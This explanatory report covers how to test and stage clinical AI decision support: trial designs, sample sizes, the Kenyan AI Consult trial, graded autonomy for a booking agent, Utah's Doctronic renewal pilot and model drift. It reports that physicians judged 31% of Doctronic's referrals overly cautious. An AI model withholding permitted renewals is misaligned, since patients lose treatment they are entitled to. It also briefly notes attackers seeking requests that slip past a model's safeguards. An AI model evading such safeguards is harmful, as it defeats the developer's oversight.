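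*Decision support for computed tomography in the emergency department* (Andruchow, Grigat and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of similar software in Calgary that randomized 225 emergency physicians at five sites. When a physician in one group ordered a head scan, a window opened with the rule and a recommendation, but physicians used it in only 38% of eligible cases. In that group, the odds of a scan were 0.93 times those in the control group (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.10). The interval includes both no effect and a reduction as large as the raw one at Kaiser Permanente, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Kaiser Permanente may have done better because its leaders backed the rule, or its result may partly reflect other causes that the study design could not exclude.

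Reviewers have noticed that studies without controls tend to report a benefit. *Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care* (Wallace, Uijen and colleagues, 2016) excluded five uncontrolled before-and-after studies from its analysis. All five had reported a benefit, including one of the head rule. Of the 18 studies with a control group or a time series, 10 reported an improvement in the main outcome. If uncontrolled studies were no more likely than these to report a benefit, the chance of all five doing so would be only about 1 in 20.

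| Area | Studies | Improved the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee and neck injuries | 6 | 5 |
| Heart disease and chest pain | 6 | 3 |
| Sore throat | 5 | 2 |
| Head injuries | 1 | 0 |

The rules that worked most reliably tell a doctor when to skip an X-ray. Three of the four studies of cardiovascular risk scores, which give the doctor a probability but no instruction, found no effect on treatment or on patients' cholesterol. The lack of an instruction may be one reason, but prescribing a drug for years is also a bigger step than skipping an X-ray. Wallace and colleagues found no clear link between how often clinicians used a rule and whether it improved the main outcome.

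A hospital therefore cannot judge a system by how often staff use it. Kharel and colleagues describe a trial in which pop-up reminders raised the recorded use of the Ottawa ankle rules from 62% to 93% but may also have increased the number of X-rays. Only five of the 22 studies in their review were randomized, and 16 had no control group.

### What to randomize

The simplest trial randomizes individual patients or cases. The Wisconsin court in effect did this when it used case numbers to decide whether a judge saw the risk score. Other trials randomize clusters, which are groups of patients who share a doctor, clinic or hospital. The choice depends on how far the effect of the advice can spread.

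| Design | Who gets the system | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Patients or cases picked by chance | Software can show the advice for one case at a time, and no other case is affected | Staff apply what they have learned to the cases without advice |
| Cluster | Doctors, clinics or hospitals picked by chance | The change includes training or a new policy | It takes more patients, and a few odd clusters can distort the result |
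| Stepped-wedge | All sites in the end, switching over in random order | Every site will get the system, but the installers can manage only a few at a time | More sites have the system in later months, so a trend over time can look like an effect |
| Randomized rollout in two waves | A first wave picked by chance, then everyone else | Places or support staff are limited at first | The comparison ends when the second wave starts, so it misses slow effects |

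A stepped-wedge trial is a randomized rollout in many waves. Analysts have to adjust for the calendar date, and the sites have to record outcomes throughout. This design is a poor choice for a system that might do serious harm, because it commits every site to adopting the system. Any stepped-wedge plan needs a rule for stopping the rollout between waves.

Randomizing individual letters at the skin clinic would be easy, because the software can show advice for one letter and hide it for the next, but it could exaggerate the benefit of the advice. The patients compete for the same urgent appointments, so if the advice moves one patient with cancer up the list, a patient whose letter came without advice may wait longer. Part of the difference between the groups would then come from harm to the control group. Randomizing whole clinics avoids this problem, provided they do not share appointments.

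### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in imaging from 60% to 50%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 follows from the two conventions. Here *n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385 patients per group.

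That is enough if the team randomizes patients one by one. If it randomizes hospitals, it needs more patients, because those at one hospital share doctors and practices, so each additional patient there adds less new information. The intracluster correlation (*ρ*) measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between hospitals. With *m* patients per hospital, the team has to multiply its sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. For 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so the trial needs about 1,150 patients per group, or 12 hospitals in each group and 24 in all.

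Recruiting for longer does little to reduce the number of hospitals needed. With 400 patients per hospital instead of 100, the team would still need nine hospitals per group, and it would need at least eight however many patients it recruited. The Canadian team managed with 12 hospitals in total because it matched them in pairs and compared each with its own previous year, which removes some of the variation between hospitals. It also planned for about 400 patients per hospital per year.

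Rare outcomes require far larger trials. Detecting a drop in an outcome's rate from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. This is why most of the randomized trials that Wallace and colleagues reviewed measured what doctors did instead of what happened to patients. Measuring decisions is reasonable when other evidence links the decision to the outcome. For example, skipping a needless X-ray spares the patient radiation, but a more complete medical note may not improve patients' health.

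### Trials of AI systems up to 2023

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. In 70 of them (81%), the main result favoured the AI system. That is far above the 10 in 18 for primary care rules, but the two reviews cover very different kinds of trial. The AI review excluded simple formulas such as logistic regression, and 37 of its 86 trials (43%) came from gastroenterology, where the software typically analyses video during a bowel examination and marks growths the doctor might miss. Four research groups ran 24 of those 37 trials.

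More than half of the 86 trials measured detection or diagnostic performance as their main result. Finding more growths is only a step towards preventing cancer, since some of the extra growths would never have caused harm. Only seven trials measured a change in clinical decisions, and in these, accurate information did not always lead to action. In one trial, predictions of death prompted cancer doctors to have more conversations with patients about serious illness. In another, software identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors did not prescribe more anti-clotting drugs.

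Most of the trials (63%) took place at a single centre, and the median number of patients was 359. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, 18 found that AI shortened it, 13 found that AI lengthened it, and 21 found no significant change.

Han and colleagues warn that journals and researchers may be more likely to publish favourable results. In a hypothetical case where another 86 trials had finished but gone unpublished, and 40% of those had favoured the AI system, the share of all 172 trials favouring AI would be 61% instead of 81%.

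### The registry in 2026

A register of trials can in principle reveal such gaps, because researchers enter a study before they know its result. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, by the end of April 2026. About 2,600 of them (30.5%) were randomized, some 2,500 more than Han and colleagues found. Many of these trials are still running, and Rokach's definition of an AI study is much broader than Han and colleagues', so the difference is not a count of unpublished trials. Rokach did not check which completed trials had published their results, so the size of the bias remains unknown.

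The registry shows that the field has changed since the 2024 review. Registrations of studies in which AI works with clinical text rose from 36 in 2018 to 252 in 2025. The share of randomized studies dropped to 26% in 2021–2023 and recovered to about 34% in 2025. Still, 38% of all registered studies test a model on past data and another 21% are silent trials. Neither design can show an effect on care.

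The studies are also small. The median is 193 participants, and 35% enrol fewer than 100. A randomized trial with 193 patients could reliably detect a fall in imaging from 60% to 40%, but would probably miss a fall to 50%. (Rokach used language models to sort the studies, and some of the published figures conflict, so the percentages are approximate.)

### AI Consult in Kenya

One of the first large trials to measure a language model's effect on patients took place at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. The clinician decides what to do about them. According to Michigan Public (2026), the trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that is now far behind the best.

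*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier quality improvement study at Penda, covers 39,849 visits and reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a survey, every clinician who had the tool said it improved the quality of their care.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial with 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. Fifty-two had the tool, and 51 used the same record system without it. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. ReachMD reports that it occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

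The tool improved the clinicians' work. Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which visits involved AI found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and nobody linked a serious adverse event to the tool. Hospital admissions and deaths were similar in the two groups.

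Better decisions may have made little difference because about 98% of patients had no treatment failure anyway. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. A rough calculation that ignores clustering and assumes groups of about equal size gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The tool could therefore have prevented one failure in five, or caused a fair number of extra ones, without the trial detecting it.

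Two weeks may also be too short to detect some of the tool's benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that she would have sent home an infant with a whooshing heart sound if the tool had not flagged the case. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Missing it might have led to serious illness a year later without causing treatment failure within 14 days. This is a single case, so it cannot establish how often the tool helps.

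Even so, the trial should change what a hospital expects from buying the tool. From the earlier study alone, it could reasonably have expected healthier patients, but now it can expect better notes and decisions, with no demonstrated effect on short-term health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the improvement in its headline, although it also reports that patient outcomes did not significantly change. Readers can tell which result the researchers had meant to rely on only because the trial had a named main outcome.

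### Cost and delay

Many developers and hospitals object that trials like these are slow and expensive, and that patients lose out while they wait for a useful system. At Penda, AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year, according to the earlier study. If that is right, withholding it from half of Penda's visits for 12 weeks, about as long as the trial took to enrol its patients, would lead to diagnostic errors in roughly 2,500 visits that the tool could have prevented.

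But the same trial found no sign that patients without the tool fared worse over the next two weeks. Before a trial, nobody knows whether delaying a tool withholds a benefit or protects people from harm. The earlier study could not show which was true because it measured errors, and neither could the clinicians' enthusiasm.

The delay also does less harm if the system could not have reached everyone at once. A hospital network that can train staff at only five clinics a month has to make the others wait. If it chooses the order at random instead of starting with the most eager clinics, those still waiting become a fair control group, and patients wait no longer on average. One health system has used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, to introduce AI software that writes up consultations and test its effect on clinicians' well-being.

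The Calgary trial avoided leaving anyone out in another way, by giving every physician decision support for either head injuries or suspected blood clots in the lungs. Each group served as the control for the other. The team took the number of scans from administrative records, whereas the Canadian neck trial needed a study nurse at each hospital to identify eligible patients. A randomized rollout can therefore cost little more than ordinary adoption if the hospital already records the outcome, but it costs considerably more if experts have to judge each outcome, as in Kenya.

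A trial of the skin clinic's system could measure the share of cancer patients whom a dermatologist sees within two weeks. To detect a rise from 70% to 85%, the trial needs about 118 cancer patients per group, or 139 if each clinic contributes ten and the intracluster correlation is 0.02. A clinic with 1,000 referrals a year sees about ten cancers in six months, so the trial needs 28 clinics for half a year. Fourteen clinics, chosen at random, start with the system, and the rest receive it six months later. The clinics already record the dates of referrals and appointments, and the pathologists' reports identify the cancers.

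The argument is weaker for software that a company could switch on everywhere at once. Then the control group waits only because of the trial, and the company has to justify that wait. It can if a mistake could injure someone and nobody has yet measured the software's effect on patients, but usually not if the software only drafts appointment letters, because staff can see and correct the mistakes.

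A small clinic cannot run a trial of this size, so it has to rely on trials elsewhere and its own checks of accuracy and use. A company with hundreds of customers can and should run one by randomizing the order in which they get access, which is harder to do once all of them have the system.

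## Deciding when an agent may act with less supervision

If a trial shows that the skin clinic's patients do better when dermatologists have the system's advice, the clinic may then want the system to book appointments, or even reject referrals, without waiting for a dermatologist each time. Experience with clinical decision rules offers very little guidance on this step, because the rules almost always leave the action to a clinician.

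Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, sort medical agents into three levels. An assisted agent makes suggestions. A cooperative agent carries out parts of a task, but a clinician reviews its output before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs the whole task and calls in a person only for exceptions. The paper concludes that no current system is fully autonomous. Its scheme has no level between reviewing all output before anyone acts on it and reviewing only exceptions, which is where a clinic faces its hardest decisions.

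### Four levels of authority

A clinic can fill that gap by granting authority in smaller steps. The table shows how this might work for an agent that books appointments.

| Level | Enter when | Stop or step back when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose only: a dermatologist reads the proposal and makes the booking | The system has passed a local test and a silent trial | Dermatologists catch too few planted errors | Lead dermatologist |
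| Act after approval: the agent makes the booking once a dermatologist approves it | Patients do no worse with the advice than without it | A booking differs from what the dermatologist approved | Lead dermatologist |
| Act with later review: the agent books at once, and a dermatologist checks every booking within a day | The highest plausible rate of serious errors is below the clinic's limit, and staff can undo a booking in time | A serious error occurs, or unchecked bookings pile up | Hospital's medical director |
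| Act with sampled review: a dermatologist checks a random sample of bookings | The error rate meets a stricter limit, based on many more cases | The sample shows too many errors, or a serious error turns up outside it | Medical director, after an outside review |

The clinic should set a numerical threshold for each condition before the stage begins. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar requirements whenever a medical AI system moves to a new phase: acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure, and a record of unresolved risks. It also treats autonomy as a permission that the hospital can revoke. The plan is only a proposal, and clinicians keep control in all four of its phases.

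Someone responsible for the patients should decide whether to give the agent more authority, not the vendor or a manager whose budget benefits. Reducing that authority should be much easier. Any dermatologist on duty should be able to suspend the agent without asking permission, and the clinic can debate the reasons afterwards. Anthropic similarly pulled back when it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

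The clinic can supervise some of the agent's actions less closely than others. If the agent asks a family doctor for a photograph it doesn't need, the request wastes a few minutes, so the clinic can soon move such requests to sampled review. Wrongly rejecting a referral can do more harm. A patient who believes a mole is harmless may not come back for a year, so a check made weeks later could be too late. The clinic might reasonably keep requiring a dermatologist's approval for rejections permanently.

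### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes an error in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately:

*p* = 3/*n*

A record of 250 cases without an error is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 cases. The clinic needs 3,000 cases without an error to lower that upper limit to 0.1%. It can continue after a single error, but the error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, or 1.9% for 250 cases.

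This is also why the Canadian CT Head Rule's validated sensitivity of 100% came with a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%. However many patients a study enrols, only those who have the condition can reveal a miss, and about 40 of them without a miss can support no more than that. (A two-sided interval, the usual kind in medical journals, uses 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which gives 9% for 40 patients.)

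An agent's record has the same weakness. If 5% of requests are dangerous to approve, 250 requests contain about 12 of these. Even if the agent refuses all 12, it may still approve more than one in five such requests in future. A clinic that reports "250 cases without an error" should also report how many of those cases involved a request that was dangerous to approve.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss some, the clinic has to divide the limit by the share they catch, which it can estimate by planting errors.

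| Cases with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

The record is nearly worthless if the reviewer approves almost everything. If the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, like the hypothetical dermatologist who accepted 95 of 100 wrong recommendations, 250 cases with no errors caught are still consistent with an error rate of 24%.

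The early cases may also be easier than later ones. A cautious clinic will sensibly start its agent on simple referrals, but a clean record on those doesn't justify giving it complicated ones. The clinic has to start a new count for each harder group.

Finally, the cases may not be independent. Suppose the agent's errors come from the layout of the letters, and 30 family doctors wrote all 3,000 test letters, each using their own template. The clinic then has closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the agent could still fail on one template in ten. A fault can also appear suddenly. If the family doctors' software starts to put biopsy results on a second page that the agent never opens, the agent may make the same mistake in thousands of letters before anyone notices. A doctor who overlooked the second page would harm only their own patients. The clinic cannot calculate the risk of such a change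 from past cases, so it also needs to cap how many actions the agent may take before someone checks its work.

A clinic with 1,000 referrals a year can't collect this evidence alone. If the agent proposes to reject 300 referrals a year, reaching 3,000 proposed rejections would take ten years. Several clinics could pool their cases if they all use the same version of the agent and agree on what counts as an error.

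### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has put a similar sequence into a contract. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the country's first state-approved program that lets an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

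A patient proves their identity online and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

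The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Upper limit on the error rate if the record is clean so far |
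|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | 0.24% |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

These phases match the last three levels of authority, but the contract defines them by the number of patients. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, without setting any pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves to phase two, but gives no figure. An official will therefore see the result, say 91% agreement, before deciding whether it is high enough.

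The contract's terms for stopping the pilot are stronger. Either the state office or the company can end it at any time for any reason, and the office's director can amend the plan in writing after consulting the state's licensing division.

Published accounts disagree about the phases. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. If the categories are the nine drug classes in the contract, that would be 2,250 renewals instead of 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, although the contract requires a review of all of them. Patients and doctors who read these accounts could easily misjudge how closely anyone will check the system.

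The contract lists 192 drugs that differ widely in risk. They include vitamin E, the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm but can also cause dangerous rhythms. In a sample of 250 patients, many of these drugs will come up once or not at all. A drug that accounts for one request in 200 has a 29% chance of not appearing. The state could instead grant authority drug by drug, starting with those where a wrong renewal does little harm.

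### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals.

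The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so this check could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, the second physician never saw it. A fairer procedure would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician, who wouldn't know what the first had decided.

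The sample was small. If it covered 250 requests, for example, the system recommended about 180 renewals, and neither physician was satisfied with about five of them. The true rate of such renewals could then be as high as about 6%. But a request for more information is not the same as a harmful error. The state's status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk from the reported disagreements as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate" and recorded no serious safety incidents.

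*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the state's medical board, also reports that the reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. That is a sensible standard for judgement calls, since no system can agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new drug, the physician had no way of knowing about it. To test for this, a doctor would have to interview some of the patients independently. The state has since begun an outside evaluation.

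The results also show why a developer's earlier figures need checking in the new setting. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Fortune reports. According to the contract, that figure is for treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases. Neither figure measures how well the system decides whether a patient should stay on a drug.

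The system referred a case to a physician when it did not recommend renewal, and the physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is welcome in a new system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, physicians will have to review a new set of cases, because the old ones came from a more cautious system.

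### The dispute over the pilot

Supporters argue that the pilot should be compared with how patients get renewals now. According to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. If the system asks more questions than a busy doctor would, it could make mistakes and still be safer than current practice.

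Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the licensing board's concern about later phases. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the pilot's five-member oversight board consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since formed a working group with the licensing board.

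The American College of Physicians (2026) raises the most important objection: agreement rates alone do not establish safety. Two systems can each agree with physicians 97% of the time even if one system's errors involve vitamins and the other's involve blood thinners. The college also worries that reviewers will trust the system too much. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the system acts alone, including evidence on missed problems and on prescription renewals that the system wrongly denies.

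Neither side has the evidence to settle the matter. After three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It could get that evidence from a randomized trial that offers the service to half of the patients who apply, leaves the rest to renew as usual, and compares missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. The trial would not have to wait for phase three, because physicians could keep approving every renewal while it ran.

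Responsibility is also unsettled. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The contract leaves patients free to sue the company. But it protects a doctor from professional discipline if the doctor's only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, so the name on a prescription doesn't show that the doctor made any decision about it.

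Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, which suggests the state was not rushing. If the pilot reaches phase three, the planned review of 5–10% of renewals may be too little or more than enough, depending on volume. Suppose a fault affects 1% of renewals. At 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample contains ten cases and has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. At 20,000 a month, it contains 1,000 cases and will almost certainly include several. The state should therefore set a minimum number of reviews. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of renewals, physicians need to review about 300, the value of *n* at which 3/*n* equals 1%.

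### Staged releases by AI developers

AI developers also release powerful models in stages, but the stages usually differ in who gets access. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organizations, for use in securing their software. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

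The wider release thus depended at least partly on these safeguards, and not only on a good record among the first users. Such a record would have been weak evidence, because organizations securing their own software have little reason to misuse the model, so their cases are easier than those in a general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which is a reason to restrict the model but does not show when a wider release would be safe.

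To justify the June step, a developer needs to know how often dangerous requests get past the safeguards. The 3/*n* formula can't estimate this rate, because it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Attackers look for a request that works, and once one finds it, thousands of people can copy it. A developer has to hire skilled people to attack the safeguards and plan for what happens when someone succeeds. Utah faces a smaller version of this problem, since outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses.

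Deciding who may use a model is separate from deciding what it may do unsupervised, which depends on how well it has proven itself in each use. Anthropic can decide which hospitals may use a model, but a hospital with access still has to decide whether the model may book an appointment unsupervised, and the model's wide availability is not evidence that it should be allowed to.

### What the law requires

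American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah's AI office can waive state rules for a pilot, but the contract states that federal law still applies. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot is going ahead because the agency has chosen not to act, which is less secure than having its approval.

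For medical software in general, federal law distinguishes roughly between advice and action. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. An agent that rejects referrals before anyone reads them would not be exempt, and its maker would generally need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

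In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment must usually be assessed by an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk and requires it to be designed so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, though these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Rejecting a referral could well qualify as such a decision.

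None of these laws sets a number of supervised cases after which an agent may act alone. A hospital that complies with all of them still has to choose its own limit for serious errors and work out how many cases it needs.

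## Handling updates, changing conditions and withdrawal

A record of 3,000 cases without an error is evidence about one version of a system, used on patients from one period. Van Calster and colleagues observe that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. The average age of patients rises, new treatments appear, and hospitals change how they measure and record things.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but a given input still indicates the same risk. For example, a new practice may start referring younger patients to a skin clinic, which changes the mix of referral letters but not the risk that a given letter indicates. In concept drift, the same findings come to indicate a different risk, as when a better operation lowers the death rate among patients who are just as ill as before. The clinic can detect covariate shift from the letters alone, but it needs patient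 outcomes to detect concept drift.

A system built on a language model can also change when nobody at the clinic has touched it. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the provider may release a new version of the model, or a vendor may edit the instructions or the documents the system searches. Any of these can alter the system's behaviour without a visible change to the surrounding code.

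### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

A model can also seem to get worse because its alerts help doctors prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Once doctors see the alerts, they treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Positive predictive value drops from 40% to 10% and sensitivity from 67% to 33%, although the model's predictions are the same.

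A harmful model can look better once it is in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the centre wants to give it to fewer dying patients and decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model from the records of its past patients, all of whom received radiotherapy. Those with fast-growing tumours died sooner, so the model predicts short survival for patients like them, and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours than on slow-growing ones, so without it these patients die even sooner, which seems to confirm the prediction.

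As an invented example, suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 would survive six months with it and 20 without it.

| | Alerts, before use | Alerts, in use | Radiotherapy model, before use | Radiotherapy model, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate or die | 60 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 90 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
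| AUC | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw the model that halved deterioration and keep the one that led to 20 more deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in a simple setting, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether a model did harm, provided one knows what doctors did before. A falling AUC means the model helped if doctors started treating high-risk patients whom nobody treated earlier, and a rising AUC means it did harm if they stopped treating patients with a poor outlook whom everyone treated earlier. The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no finding and that the mix of patients stays the same, so a real hospital can't use it as a test. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because in the same setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nobody's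 treatment, or only treatment that made no difference.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors acting on alerts. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

Anyone who knows how many cases the alerts prevented can correct the bias. In the example above, adding the 30 prevented cases to the 10 observed ones restores the positive predictive value of 40%. But prevented cases aren't recorded, so Ansari and colleagues estimate their number from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. The estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. Their method also allows only one yes-or-no prediction per patient,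 so it doesn't suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

A simpler remedy is to hide the tool's output for a random share of patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a tool, hiding its output may put those patients at risk. The skin clinic has an easier problem because an urgent appointment does not change whether a patient has melanoma, so the pathologist's diagnosis remains a fair test of the predictions.

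### Three ways to update a prediction model

The mildest update changes only the intercept, the constant in the model's formula. Suppose a model assigns a 2% risk to 500 patients, 10% to 300 and 40% to 200. It predicts 120 cases, but only 71 occur. Subtracting 0.69 from the intercept halves every patient's odds, because e^−0.69 is about 0.5. The three risks become 1%, 5.3% and 25%, for a total of 71 predicted cases, and the AUC does not change.

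The second method also multiplies the log odds by a slope, which corrects predictions that are too extreme. The third keeps the same predictors but re-estimates all their weights, so it can change how patients rank by predicted risk. The Tufts team tried all three on the models it had tested on clinical trial data, and *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports how much of the calibration error each removed.

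| Update | Median calibration error removed: heart attack and unstable angina | Median calibration error removed: general population |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 60% | 57% |
| Intercept and slope | 76% | 97% |
| All weights | 85% | 97% |

In the team's net benefit results, correcting two numbers prevented as much harm as refitting the whole model, and it takes far fewer patients. Correcting only the intercept was sometimes not enough. For chronic heart failure, where the predictions were much too extreme, it removed only 23% of the error. The team appears to have fitted and judged the updates on the same patients, so a hospital should expect somewhat smaller gains. Even after a complete refit, more than a fifth of the general-population evaluations still showed harm at half or twice the average risk.

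An update can also undo a model's success. After the deterioration model is introduced, only 10% of flagged patients deteriorate, because the alerts prompt doctors to treat them. A statistician who recalibrates the model on these records will lower the predicted risk for such patients from 40% to 10%. If doctors act only on risks above 20%, they will stop treating these patients, and 30 more in every 100 will deteriorate. Before recalibrating, the hospital has to find out how much treatment the alerts have prompted.

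### What a clinic can change in a language model

The skin clinic cannot change the weights of a language model it uses over the internet. But if the system gives a numerical risk, the clinic can apply the first two updates to that number, or leave the number alone and move the threshold. If the threshold is 2%, halving every patient's odds puts the same patients on the urgent list as raising the threshold to 3.9%.

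New instructions are closer to refitting all the weights, since they can change how patients are ranked, but no formula predicts their effect. An instruction to take transplants more seriously may also change how the system treats letters that don't mention a transplant. The clinic therefore has to test new instructions on fresh letters.

Narrowing what the system is used for is often the safest change. If most errors occur in letters without a photograph, the clinic can send those straight to a dermatologist, and the system will still handle the other letters as it did in testing. Changing the model version is the most drastic option. Good results with the old version are a reason to test the new one, but they don't show that the new one works.

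### Testing a changing system or a fixed version

Even the Ottawa ankle rules took three years to reach a large impact study. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A three-year study of any of these models would probably end long after its users had switched to another one.

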